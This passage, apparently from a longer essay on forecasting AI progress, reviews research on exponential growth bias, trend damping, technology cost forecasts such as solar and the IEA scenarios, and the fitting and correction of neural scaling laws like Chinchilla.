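Doubling times probably help because they make the arithmetic easier. With a doubling time of three days, thirty days means ten doublings, or a factor of 1,024, which many people can work out in their heads. If the same growth is given as 26 percent a day, they have to multiply 1.26 by itself thirty times, which hardly anyone can do. Schonger and Sele recommend converting a growth rate into a doubling time by dividing 72 by the percentage. For 9 percent a day, this gives 8 days.

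The median answers to the fast-growth question look less strange when converted back into rates. An answer of 15,000 implies growth of 9.5 percent a day instead of the actual 26 percent, and an answer of 256,000 implies a doubling time of 3.7 days instead of 3. The second group misjudged the speed only modestly, but over ten doublings that error made its forecast too low by a factor of four.

The same medians make it possible to check the formulas that researchers use for the bias. In one formula, by Levy and Tasoff, a person's estimate is a mixture of the correct exponential value and a linear one:

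estimate = w × exponential value + (1 − w) × linear value

The linear value adds the same number of cases every day as on the first day. For the group with growth rates, w is about 0.15 for slow growth and less than 0.01 for fast growth. A simplified version of Wagenaar and Sagaria's formula, with α fixed at 1, does somewhat better, but its β also falls, from 0.63 to 0.39. Group medians are a crude test, since each person could have their own constant value. Still, neither formula describes both answers with a single number, and both indicate that the bias is larger when growth is faster.

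The question about slowing the disease produced the largest share of low answers. Answering it requires subtracting one forecast from another, which most people did not seem to do. Only 23 percent of the growth-rate group and 15 percent of the doubling-time group gave exactly the difference between their own two forecasts, and most of the others gave less. Schonger and Sele also analysed the people who answered this question before the two simpler ones, excluding inconsistent answers. For each additional case in the difference between a person's forecasts, the answer rose by only 0.37 cases with growth rates and 0.14 with doubling times. People underestimate the gap between the outcomes of two growth rates even more than their errors in each forecast would imply, and using doubling times does not correct this.

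### Do people know how wrong they are?

Schonger and Sele also asked participants what they thought of the others' answers to the fast-growth question. In the growth-rate group, 83 percent believed that most of the others had answered too low, as did 91 percent of the doubling-time group. They were right, but most of them had made the same error. Knowing about the bias evidently does little to prevent it.

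People also overrate the accuracy of their own estimates. Levy and Tasoff reported this in 2017, and Cordes, Foltice and Langer measured it question by question in *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (2019). The 76 participants were business students at a German university who had studied compound interest extensively the year before. They answered 14 questions about investments and savings, first without a pocket calculator and then with one. After each answer, they estimated the probability that it was within 10 percent of the correct value. They could earn more money by answering accurately and by judging their accuracy well.

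Without the calculator, the students gave themselves a 37 percent chance on average of being that close, but they were that close in 8 percent of cases. The median answer was 54 percent too low when they estimated a future value and 41 percent too high when they worked backwards from a future value to a present one. Both errors come from underestimating growth.

Cordes and colleagues call an error arithmetic if it disappears once a person has a calculator, and conceptual if it remains. On simple questions, such as the future value of a single investment, a calculator raised the share of answers within 10 percent of the correct value from 11 to 89 percent. These students knew how compound growth works but could not do the sums in their heads. On the hardest questions, such as the value of a savings plan with yearly contributions, the share rose only from 2 to 10 percent, yet the students put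 their chance of being right at 59 percent.

The students did not recognise this difference when deciding how much to offer for the calculator. On average, they offered 8.27 euros to use it on the simplest questions and 8.65 euros on the hardest. It actually raised the payments they received by 8.23 euros on the simplest questions and 1.62 euros on the hardest.

Mathematical training reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*, a protocol for a review of the research, cites studies that found it even among people with advanced mathematical education. People can know the formula, as the business students did from their training, and still show the bias if they answer by intuition.

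### A specialist with a logarithmic chart

An AI specialist who reads a doubling time off a logarithmic chart, such as METR's chart of time horizons, has almost every advantage that these experiments identified. The axis turns exponential growth into a straight line, the rate is given as a doubling time, and the specialist knows the mathematics and has a calculator. The classic bias should therefore be small in a forecast that only continues the line. This prediction combines results from separate studies, none of which tested specialists in their own field or all the aids together. It also assumes that the specialist does the calculation. They may fall back on intuition in conversation or when judging whether a forecast sounds plausible.

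Specialists would still be prone to other errors. Measurements of AI capability are noisy, which makes exponential growth harder to recognise and its doubling time uncertain. A quantity grows by a factor of 1,024 in five years if it doubles every six months, but by a factor of 380 if it doubles every seven. A specialist who compares two such scenarios without calculating both may underestimate the difference, like the Swiss students who underestimated the effect of slowing a disease. Forecasts that combine several growing quantities, such as computing power, spending and algorithmic efficiency, resemble the savings plans more than the single investments, so a specialist may set up the calculation wrongly and still feel confident in the result.

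The experiments also measure only one kind of mistake. The researchers generated the numbers from an exponential formula or told people the growth rate, and counted the exponential continuation as correct. A participant who expected growth to slow would have scored badly. People often flatten trends this way when they extrapolate ordinary time series, and their forecasts could be the closest when the real curve is a sigmoid.

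## Time-series experiments: why people flatten trends

In a judgmental forecasting task, people look at a series of past values, such as fifty months of sales, and estimate the next few without calculating. Unlike participants in function-learning experiments, they know the values follow one another in time, and they usually see all of them at once. They often forecast a flatter trend than the past values show, which psychologists call trend damping.

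Suppose a company's sales were 100, 110, 120 and 130. Continuing the trend gives 140, 150 and 160, but someone who damps it might forecast 137, 143 and 148. If sales had instead fallen from 130 to 100 in the same steps, damped forecasts would be above the trend, for instance 93 instead of 90. In both cases, damping means that the gap between the forecasts and the trend grows the further ahead someone forecasts. A forecaster who is 3 below the trend at every step has the same slope as the trend, so they haven't damped it.

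In an early study, *Factors affecting judgmental forecasts and confidence intervals* (1989), Lawrence and Makridakis gave eighteen series to 350 MBA students and compared their forecasts with simple regression. The students' forecasts lay below rising trends and above falling ones. In *Graphs versus tables* (1996), Harvey and Bolger found that people underestimated trends far more when they read the data in a table than on a graph.

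### Three explanations

*Trend Damping* (Harvey and Reimers, 2013) compares three competing explanations. The oldest is that people start from the last value and adjust it too little. In the sales example, they would start at 130 and add 7 instead of the 10 the trend requires.

The second explanation is that the design of the experiments causes the flattening. Participants usually forecast many series in a row, some steep and some shallow, and may pull each forecast towards the average trend they have seen. This is reasonable if they are unsure how steep the trend in a noisy series is.

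The third explanation is that people have adapted to a world in which trends fade. Growing populations, tumours and new technologies typically follow sigmoids, so someone used to them would expect a steep trend to flatten even if the data show no sign of it yet.

The last two explanations share a simple form:

forecast trend = w × trend in the data + (1 − w) × typical trend

The weight w lies between 0 and 1 and should be smaller when the data are noisier. The two explanations differ in whether the typical trend comes from the experiment or from life outside it. Both imply that people will steepen a trend shallower than the typical one, which Harvey and Reimers call anti-damping. Adjusting too little from the last value cannot produce anti-damping.

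### Separating the explanations

In each of their three online experiments, participants saw 50 points on a chart and clicked to mark the next eight. The first experiment used curves of the form

y = 50 + 300 × (x/50)^k

where y is the height in pixels and x the position in the series. The curve slows down if k is below 1, is straight if k is 1, and speeds up if k is above 1. Each person forecast 20 series and saw the correct values after each one. Harvey and Reimers analysed the answers of 662 people.

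Participants flattened most of the accelerating curves but steepened the two that slowed down. They also steepened one accelerating curve, k = 1.25, when it had little noise and was the shallowest in its set. More noise generally strengthened both tendencies. Two curves appeared in both a mostly shallow set and a mostly steep one, and participants forecast lower values for them in the shallow set.

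The second experiment used straight lines and paid participants, with bonuses for accuracy. One group saw five lines with slopes between 0.6 and 3.8 pixels per period, and the other saw five with slopes between 3.0 and 6.2. Some of the average slopes of their forecasts were:

| True slope | Shallow set, low noise | Shallow set, high noise | Steep set, low noise | Steep set, high noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
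| 0.6 | 0.89 | 1.20 | – | – |
| 2.2 | 2.32 | 2.28 | – | – |
| 3.0 | 2.80 | 2.78 | 3.03 | 3.51 |
| 3.8 | 3.34 | 3.15 | 3.68 | 3.90 |
| 4.6 | – | – | 4.15 | 4.39 |
| 6.2 | – | – | 5.42 | 4.89 |

People's forecasts doubled the slope of the shallowest line when it was noisy and cut the slope of the steepest by about a fifth. For the noisy line with a slope of 3.0, one group's forecasts were too steep and the other's were slightly too flat. The table also gives a rough value for w. The true slope rises by 3.2 from the shallowest to the steepest line in each set. The forecast slopes rose by about three quarters of that amount with low noise. With high noise, they rose by 61 percent of it in the shallow set and 43 percent in the steep set.

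Moving towards the set's average does not fully explain the flattening. The middle line of the steep set has a slope of 4.6, equal to the set's average, so people who only moved towards the average would not have changed it. With low noise, participants flattened it to 4.15.

In the third experiment, each person therefore saw a single series, so there was no other trend to average it with. Harvey and Reimers analysed 965 people's forecasts. Participants still damped the straight and accelerating series, so averaging within the experiment can't be the whole explanation. This damping appeared under every rule Harvey and Reimers used for excluding extreme answers. Participants also steepened the decelerating series a little, but this effect was clear only under the main exclusion rule. It was barely significant under a looser rule and disappeared when no one was excluded.

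The clear cases of steepening come from the first two experiments, where averaging could have caused them. The clear damping of a single series could come from too little adjustment. A person who adjusted too little and also drifted towards the average of recent series would therefore produce all the robust results. Harvey and Reimers reject this kind of under-adjustment in favour of adaptation, but only the fragile result, the steepening of a single series, rules out this combination of under-adjustment and averaging.

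Other evidence does suggest that outside experience matters. Harvey and Reimers cite a 1983 study in which Gideon Keren asked people in Canada and Israel to continue a table of food prices that rose exponentially. Both groups damped the trend, but the Israelis, who had lived through higher inflation, damped it much less. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but explanations based on too little adjustment or on averaging over the experiment would not predict that difference.

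Beliefs about what the data represent also affect forecasts. In the third experiment, people forecast slightly higher values when the chart was labelled "profit" than when it was labelled "loss". Either they were optimistic, or they expected managers to act against bad trends. People were also told that the series followed "real trends seen in business forecasting", so they had reason to expect it to behave like real business data.

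### A formula that flattens trends

Statisticians came to trend damping from the opposite direction. They had found that forecasts with a straight trend often overshot real data, so they looked for a formula that flattened it. Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, modified a standard method that keeps two running estimates, the current level of a series and its current change per period. Their forecast for h periods ahead is

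forecast = level + (φ + φ² + … + φ^h) × change per period

The damping factor φ (phi) usually lies between 0 and 1. At φ = 1, every future period adds the full change and the forecast is a straight line. At φ = 0 there is no trend. In between, each period adds less than the one before, and the forecast approaches a ceiling (or a floor, for a falling series) of

level + φ/(1 − φ) × change per period

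For a series that stands at 100 and has been rising by 10 per period, the forecasts are:

| Damping factor | 1 period ahead | 4 periods ahead | 12 periods ahead | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (straight line) | 110 | 140 | 220 | none |
| 0.9 | 109 | 131 | 165 | 190 |
| 0.5 | 105 | 109 | 110 | 110 |

With φ = 0.9, the first three periods add 9, 8.1 and 7.3. The forecaster can have a computer choose φ by trying different values and keeping the one that would have best predicted each past value from the values before it. A steady trend gives a φ near 1, and an erratic one gives a lower φ.

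Gardner and McKenzie (2011), in *Why the damped trend works*, interpret the damping factor φ as the probability that a trend survives each period rather than stopping at once. The expected gain is then φ times the current change in the first period, φ² times in the second, and so on, as in the damped-trend formula. Under this interpretation, someone who flattens a trend is assuming that it will run straight until it stops at an unknown time, and the smooth bend is the average of the many possible futures. Gardner (2015), in *Conservative forecasting with the damped trend*, adds that a trend lasts φ/(1 − φ) more periods on average, which is nine periods for φ = 0.9 and one for φ = 0.5.

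### The record on real series

Gardner and McKenzie tested the formula on 1,001 real series that the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis and his colleagues had collected for a competition between methods. They included company and industry sales, economic statistics and population figures. Gardner and McKenzie held back the end of each series, fitted both versions of the method to the rest, and measured how far the forecasts missed as a percentage of the actual value:

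| Periods ahead | Mean error, damped | Mean error, straight | Median error, damped | Median error, straight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3% | 8.7% | 4.2% | 4.5% |
| 6 | 17.9% | 19.7% | 9.3% | 9.1% |
| 12 | 16.7% | 19.9% | 9.3% | 10.2% |
| 18 | 21.7% | 24.8% | 11.9% | 13.0% |

Damping lowered the mean error most at long lead times, by about a sixth at twelve periods. The median error changed less and was slightly higher at six periods. Much of the benefit therefore seems to have come from avoiding very large misses on some series.

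Gardner and McKenzie fitted the damped-trend method to the 3,003 series of a later competition. The fitted trend was damped to some degree for 84 percent of the series, or 70 percent with a different way of setting the starting values. Gardner reports that only one method had beaten the damped trend in an empirical study, and that method also flattens trends, since it is equivalent to using half the slope of a line fitted to the data.

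This record is of limited use to anyone forecasting a technology, partly because the forecasts with the most periods cover little time. Gardner and McKenzie forecast yearly series only six periods ahead and quarterly ones eight, so the results for twelve and eighteen periods come entirely from monthly data and reach only a year or a year and a half ahead. They examined yearly data separately in a subset of 111 series, which included 20 yearly ones. Most of those 20 had strong trends. The method damped only about a fifth of the 20, and its average accuracy on them was about the same as that of a straight line. In the later competition, it again damped yearly series less often than monthly ones, 71 percent against 93 percent with the first set of starting values.

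The test is also limited because both versions of the method add amounts to the current level, so neither can forecast exponential growth. That would require φ above 1, which Gardner and McKenzie called "probably a dangerous option in an automatic forecasting model." Their test therefore shows that a flattening line beats a straight one on an ordinary axis. Most AI trends are plotted on logarithmic axes, where the same damping has a much larger effect. If a quantity has been doubling every period, twelve more doublings multiply it by 4,096. Applying φ = 0.9 to the doublings leaves about 6.5 of them over twelve periods, a factor of 88, and limits total growth to 512-fold however long the forecast runs.

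Some evidence also supports caution about accelerating trends. Gardner quotes Steven Schnaars, who reviewed thirty years of published forecasts for new technologies, products and markets. Schnaars concluded that forecasts relying on accelerating growth had the largest errors.

### When flattening is a mistake

As in the exponential growth experiments, damping counts as an error here only because the researchers let the trend continue. In the example with φ = 0.9, the damped forecast for twelve periods ahead is 165 and the straight-line forecast is 220. If the trend lasts, the damped forecast is too low by 55. If the trend stops after two periods, the true value is 120, so the damped forecast is too high by 45 and the straight-line forecast by 100. The damped forecast is closer if the trend stops within about nine periods.

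A single outcome is therefore weak evidence of whether someone was right to flatten a trend. If trends survive each period with probability 0.9, 28 percent of them will last all twelve periods, and in those cases a straight line will look like the better forecast. Flattening becomes a systematic mistake when trends last longer than the forecaster assumes. Gardner and McKenzie saw this with a commercial system that damped every series. When a series had a strong trend, the system's long-range forecasts were well below the data.

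The same reasoning applies to a forecaster who expects AI progress to slow. A low forecast could reflect a considered judgement that such trends rarely last, or it could come from exponential growth bias, and we can't tell which from the number alone. A record of how long comparable trends have lasted would help us tell. Sales and population series are a poor substitute for that record if technologies follow steadier trends.

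## Energy costs: experts compared with trend models

Technology costs offer a better record of how long trends last. In 2013 dollars, a solar module cost about $1,910 per watt of capacity in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013. Over roughly the same period, electricity from American nuclear plants became two or three times as expensive. Coal cost about as much in 2013 as in 1890. Farmer and Lafond (2015) start from these three histories in *How predictable is technological progress?* and ask how reliably such trends continue. Experts have also published many forecasts of energy costs, so researchers can compare the accuracy of these forecasts with that of fitted trends.

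### A trend model with noise

Gordon Moore of the chip maker Intel predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. In its generalized form, Moore's law states that a technology's cost falls by a constant percentage each year, at a rate that differs between technologies. Farmer and Lafond add noise to this rule. If y is the natural logarithm of the cost, then

y this year = y last year + μ + random shock

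where μ, the drift, is the average yearly change and K is the typical size of the shocks. Statisticians call this a random walk with drift. Its shocks are permanent. Suppose a shortage of silicon pushes the price of solar modules 20 percent above its trend. Someone who fits a straight line through all the past data expects the price to return to that line the next year. In a random walk, the price resumes its decline from the higher level.

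To forecast τ years ahead, Farmer and Lafond take the latest value of y and add τ times its average yearly change over the last m years. The expected squared error is about

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from future shocks, which accumulate. The second comes from misjudging the drift, because a small error in the slope makes the forecast more wrong every year. The two terms are equal when τ = m, so with five years of changes, the slope contributes more error than future shocks to forecasts more than five years ahead. With so few data, K is also uncertain, which doubles the expected squared error for m = 5.

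### Forecasting from past dates

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by hindcasting, which means forecasting from past dates using only earlier data. For each of 53 technologies, they took six consecutive yearly costs and forecast the cost in each later year on record, up to 20 years ahead. They then moved the starting date forward by a year and repeated this, producing 6,391 forecasts in all. They divided each error by the estimated K to pool the errors for slowly improving products such as beer with those for fast-improving ones such as DNA sequencing.

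The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as expected. Farmer and Lafond attribute the excess to autocorrelation, meaning that good and bad years tend to come in runs. They added a parameter for it, θ, and chose its value to match the errors. The chosen value, 0.63, gave a match at almost every horizon, but a weighted average of the separate estimates for each technology was only 0.25. The overall size of the error bars is therefore partly fitted, but a single parameter could not have guaranteed a match at 20 different horizons.

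A trend model's error bars thus depend on how far its past forecasts missed, not on how closely it fits the data. Estimating them this way requires many comparable data series, which forecasters of AI capability do not have.

The hindcasts also test whether forecasters should flatten trends. Farmer and Lafond found no significant tendency for costs to fall more slowly than forecast at horizons of up to 11 years. At longer horizons, costs fell slightly more slowly than forecast, although few technologies had records long enough to test this. Extending the trend without flattening it therefore worked better here than it had for company sales.

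But this result depends on which technologies Farmer and Lafond included. They began with 66 and dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen significantly, including nuclear electricity and crude oil. They based this choice on each technology's whole record, which nobody forecasting from a past date could have seen. Technologies whose early progress later reversed were more likely to be dropped, so the test probably overstates how dependably trends continue.

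### A forecast for solar modules

Farmer and Lafond used the model to forecast solar module prices from 2013. They had 33 yearly changes, with a drift of −0.10 and K = 0.15. With θ = 0.63, the expected squared error becomes approximately

K² × (1.87 × (τ + τ²/33) − 0.90)

For 2030, τ is 17. The median forecast is 0.82 × e^(−1.7), or $0.15 per watt. The typical error is 1.03 on the logarithmic scale, and two such errors in either direction correspond to multiplying or dividing the price by almost eight. The same calculation for other years gives:

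| Year | Median forecast (2013 dollars per watt) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 0.74 | 0.55 to 1.01 |
| 2018 | 0.50 | 0.19 to 1.28 |
| 2023 | 0.30 | 0.07 to 1.29 |
| 2030 | 0.15 | 0.02 to 1.18 |

Farmer and Lafond estimated about a 5 percent chance that solar modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. Their formula allows for runs of good and bad years, and without that allowance it would give about 1 percent.

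### Do other formulas predict better?

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared how well six formulas predicted the past costs of 62 technologies from earlier data. The best-known alternative to Moore's law is Wright's law, which the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright proposed in 1936. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a constant percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles.

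| Formula | What the cost depends on | Performance in hindcasts |
|---|---|---|
| Wright | Cumulative production | Best, by a small margin |
| Wright, lagged | Cumulative production a year earlier | Similar to Wright |
| Moore | Time | Close behind, slightly worse at long horizons |
| Goddard | Annual production | Worse at short horizons |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Cumulative and annual production | Worse at long horizons |
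| Nordhaus | Cumulative production and time | Good fit in-sample, large errors out-of-sample |

The two formulas with an extra variable did badly at long horizons or failed altogether, which Nagy and colleagues attributed to overfitting. The choice among the other formulas mattered little. Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas.

Moore's and Wright's laws perform alike because production usually grows exponentially. Suppose a cost falls by 20 percent each time cumulative production doubles, and production doubles every two years. The cost then falls by about 11 percent a year, and both laws fit the data equally well. Their forecasts diverge if production growth slows. If production doubles only every four years, Wright's law implies a fall of about 5 percent a year, while Moore's law still implies 11 percent.

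Wright's narrow lead is also less useful in practice than in the hindcasts, because Nagy and colleagues took production as given when they predicted cost, whereas a real forecaster must predict both. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) again found only a slight advantage for Wright's law over Moore's, and the two laws' errors usually had the same sign and were similar in size.

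### Experts and models scored on 2019 costs

In an expert elicitation, researchers ask specialists for a best estimate and a range of possible values. In the Berkeley Lab survey, for example, wind experts give a median cost, a low cost with a 10 percent chance that the actual cost will be lower, and a high cost with a 10 percent chance that it will be higher.

Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, compared expert forecasts for six energy technologies with actual costs in 2019. They did the same with forecasts made from past dates by four models based on Moore's or Wright's law. The forecasts extended at most ten years ahead, according to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from a research centre involved in the study. Each forecast had a range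 from the 5th to the 95th percentile, which should have contained the actual cost nine times out of ten. The models' ranges contained the 2019 cost much more often than the experts' did, and the models' medians were closer to it for five of the six technologies.

Both methods were too pessimistic, with median forecasts above the actual cost for five of the six technologies. Meng and colleagues think that policies and market forces had changed the whole energy sector. If so, the errors share a cause, and the six technologies provide far fewer than six independent tests. Meng and colleagues also warn against concluding that models beat experts in most cases.

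These counts also show that the experts forecast slower progress than the models for at least four technologies, since both methods' median forecasts were too high for five and the models' were closer for five. The experts' forecasts were therefore too high both because they assumed less progress than past trends implied and because costs fell faster than those trends implied, which also made the models' forecasts too high.

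The same problem appears in wind power. Berkeley Lab compared its 2015 survey with costs in 2019 and 2020 and found that costs had fallen below even the experts' low estimates. But it calls the recent fall a historical anomaly. The cost of onshore wind power had been dropping by 35 to 46 percent with each doubling of capacity, two to four times the long-term rate, so an expert who extended the long-term trend would still have forecast too high a cost.

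Outcomes also fall outside technology experts' ranges too often, as Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021) note in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts*. Experts may not have corrected this. When Meng and colleagues compared forecasts for 2030, the experts' ranges were generally still narrower than the models'.

### Solar power in official scenarios

The most familiar case is the *World Energy Outlook*, the annual report of the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body. *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, by the energy researcher Koomey, discusses a graph by Auke Hoekstra that compares successive editions with actual solar installations. Each year the agency raised its starting point to match the latest data, then projected that annual installations would stay roughly constant, which means total capacity would grow linearly. In the 2015 edition's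 central scenario, annual additions stayed below their 2013 level until at least 2035, according to the campaign group quoted in pv magazine's *Energy Watch Group releases PV graphics*.

Energy models also assumed slow progress on cost. Way, Ives and colleagues (2021), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, compared their assumptions for 2010 to 2020 with what happened. On average, the models had solar costs falling by 2.6 percent a year, whereas Way and colleagues put the actual fall at about 15 percent. Over ten years the difference is large:

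| | Fall per year | Fall over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed in energy models | 2.6% | 23% |
| Long-run trend in module prices | about 10% | about 65% |
| Actual | about 15% | about 80% |

The middle row is only a rough comparison because it uses Farmer and Lafond's average for modules alone since 1980. Still, a forecaster who continued that trend would have come much closer than the models did.

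The agency replies that its scenarios are not forecasts, a point its head, Fatih Birol, made about a recent edition, according to PV Tech's *Economic and demographic trends to create opportunities for solar*. A scenario describes what would follow from certain policies, so it isn't wrong merely because governments adopt different ones. This is a fair defence of any single scenario, but it doesn't explain why the agency kept missing in the same direction. A newer study scored every edition from 1993 to 2022, and pv magazine's *IEA’s World Energy Outlook systemically underestimates solar PV development* (2025) reports that even the most progressive scenarios vastly underestimated solar growth. Scenarios meant to cover the possible futures should sometimes include the one that happens. The same study found the projections of total energy demand largely accurate, so the agency was not bad at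 projecting in general.

The agency also publishes projections that it calls forecasts, and these have needed large corrections too. Gabbatiss (2022), in *IEA's renewables forecast grows 76% in two years after 'largest ever' revision*, found that the agency had raised its forecast of renewable energy growth by 76 percent in two years. The agency attributed the latest increase to new policies. In its 2025 *Outlook*, it projects average solar additions of 540 to 650 gigawatts a year up to 2035, according to TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035*. It is too early to judge the accuracy of that projection.

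Extrapolating solar production exponentially has also failed. Farmer and Lafond calculated that solar would supply 20 percent of the world's energy in 2027 if it kept growing by 42.5 percent a year. In 2026, solar is still far short of that share. They offered the figure as an illustration, without error bars, and cautioned that production is more likely than cost to depart from an exponential.

### What could explain the errors

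The expert cost forecasts resemble trend damping, since they were flatter than the trend. They also fit Harvey and Reimers' finding that people flatten steep trends and steepen shallow ones. Meng and colleagues found that experts' cost forecasts for 2030 were higher than the models' for more modular technologies, which manufacturers can produce in many small units, and lower for less modular ones. Nuclear power is an extreme case. Its costs in the United States rose, yet forecasts were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. Gambhir, Green and colleagues (2021) likewise report in *How Are Future Energy Technology Costs Estimated?* that forecasters expected too much progress in nuclear power and too little in offshore wind. Experts would make both errors if they pulled every forecast towards a typical rate of progress.

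Exponential growth bias is a less convincing explanation. Constant solar installations do look like the straight line that a laboratory participant might draw when continuing a curve by eye, but the agency's analysts worked from assumptions about policy, cost and demand, any of which could have produced the flat line.

Incentives may have contributed. Gambhir told Quartz, in *Is solar power getting cheaper*, that experts risk being "laughed out of the room" if they forecast an 80 percent fall within ten years. Nuclear suppliers had an interest in keeping cost estimates low. Carbon Brief's *Why solar keeps being underestimated* shows that Greenpeace, which campaigns for renewable energy, also underestimated how much solar capacity would be built, so a bias against solar cannot be the whole explanation.

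Policy assumptions probably matter more for solar. If a scenario leaves out future subsidies, it projects too little production. Under Wright's law, it then projects too high a cost, which makes further growth look unprofitable. One cautious assumption can therefore lower projected growth throughout the scenario, even if the forecasters read the cost trend correctly.

Selection bias makes the experts look worse than they were. People discuss solar forecasts because solar succeeded, but a forecaster who had doubted every promising energy technology of the 1960s would have been right about nuclear costs. Scoring forecasts against 2019 costs, after a decade of unusually fast progress, also favours whichever method expected more progress. However, *Clean technology cost projections*, a more recent data collection, cites studies that still find many projections too pessimistic for solar power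 and batteries.

Experts may do better when researchers ask them about the technology instead of its future cost. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* has experts rate how complex a design is and how much each installation needs customizing. The researchers convert these ratings into rates of cost decline seen in similar technologies. For solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the resulting ranges overlapped 83 to 100 percent of actual costs. The cost histories of all three technologies were already known, so hindsight may have improved the experts' ratings.

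## Neural scaling laws: projecting from small models to large ones

Language model developers rely on a regularity much like Wright's law for technology costs. They train many small models, measure how the error shrinks as the models and their training data grow, and fit a curve to the results. They then extend this curve, called a scaling law, to a model that may need thousands of times as much computing. Because a computer fits the curve, the biases of people who extend curves by eye matter less.

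### Loss, compute and the fitted formula

A language model learns by predicting text one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one). Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−2), or about 14 percent, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of 0. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used in training. It is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and D is the number of training tokens.

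The best-known scaling law comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

E is the floor, the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited data. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, estimated the constants as

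L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

With these values, doubling the number of parameters shrinks the second term by 21 percent. A model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens should reach a loss of 1.817 + 0.357 + 0.356 = 2.530. Training a model with 100 times as many parameters on 100 times as many tokens takes 10,000 times as much compute. The last two terms shrink to 0.072 and 0.066, so the projected loss is 1.955.

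Each hundredfold increase in compute removes about 56 percent of the remaining gap between a model's loss and the floor that loss approaches. This gap forms an almost straight line when plotted against compute on logarithmic axes, and forecasters can extend that line to larger models. However, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, cautions that the slope can differ between experimental settings and treats the law as a local empirical model.

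### Two fits, two kinds of advice

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, fitted power laws to models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. Some of the trends spanned more than seven orders of magnitude. Their formulas set no minimum for the loss, although the researchers acknowledged that it must flatten out before it reaches zero. They also calculated that developers should use most of any additional compute to train larger models. With a thousand times as much compute, a developer would train a model about 155 times as large on only about 6.5 times as much data.

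Developers largely followed this approach. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion, were each trained on about 300 billion tokens, or fewer than two tokens per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues then trained over 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters and concluded that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. Under this rule, a developer with a thousand times more compute would make both the model and its training data about 32 times larger.

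They tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about as much compute as Gopher. Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent on the MMLU exam, compared with Gopher's 60.0 percent. The formula above gives a loss of 1.97 for Chinchilla and 2.00 for Gopher, so a small difference in loss can accompany a large difference in test scores.

Hoffmann and colleagues traced part of the disagreement to the learning-rate schedule, which sets how large a model's updates are as training proceeds. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule length for all runs, which made training on less data look less effective than it was. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) instead emphasizes that Kaplan and colleagues left some parameters out of the count, studied smaller models and fitted a curve with no minimum loss. Their curve fit the small models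 well despite these problems, so the good fit did not reveal them.

The second fit was also flawed. Hoffmann and colleagues had estimated the best allocation of compute in three ways, and the parametric formula gave a different result from the other two. Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed 240 of the training runs from a published graph, reading each loss from the colour of its dot. They found that the published constants fitted these data badly and implied an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla had used 20. The reported confidence interval for one exponent, 0.454 to 0.455, was so narrow that it would have required about 600,000 training runs.

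One of the original researchers confirmed that the main cause was the fitting program stopping before it found the best values. Rounding the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 in the published text further worsened the fit. The corrected formula implies about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the other two methods. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also found the original advice robust.

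The correction matters more for long projections than for short ones, as the unrounded original constants and the re-estimated ones show:

| Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Loss, original constants | Loss, re-estimated constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10^20 | 2.53 | 2.53 |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 1.2 × 10^22 | 2.11 | 2.13 |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10^24 | 1.90 | 1.96 |
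| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | 1.79 | 1.88 |

The two versions agree for the smallest model. For the largest, the original constants give a loss of 1.79, which would be impossible at any scale under the re-estimated version because its floor is 1.82.

The fitted law can depend on how the search for its constants is set up and on which training runs are included. The usual procedure starts a search from 4,500 combinations of constants and keeps the best result. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) notes that researchers chose the limits and spacing of this grid by rule of thumb. If every model in the data has 20 tokens per parameter, model size and data grow together, and the fit can hardly separate their effects. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) fitted laws to models with a single ratio and used them to predict models with other ratios.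 The share of variance explained (R²) averaged only 0.78 for the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues and 0.50 for that of Kaplan and colleagues.

*Skaling* (2026) measured how much less accurate scaling formulas become far beyond the data they were fitted to. On one large dataset, the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues had an R² of 0.995, yet its error far beyond the data was about three times its error between data points. A modified formula nearly halved the error between points but reduced the error far beyond the data by only 6 percent. On a different selection of the data, it reduced that error much more, so a formula that predicts better within the observed range does not always predict much better beyond it.

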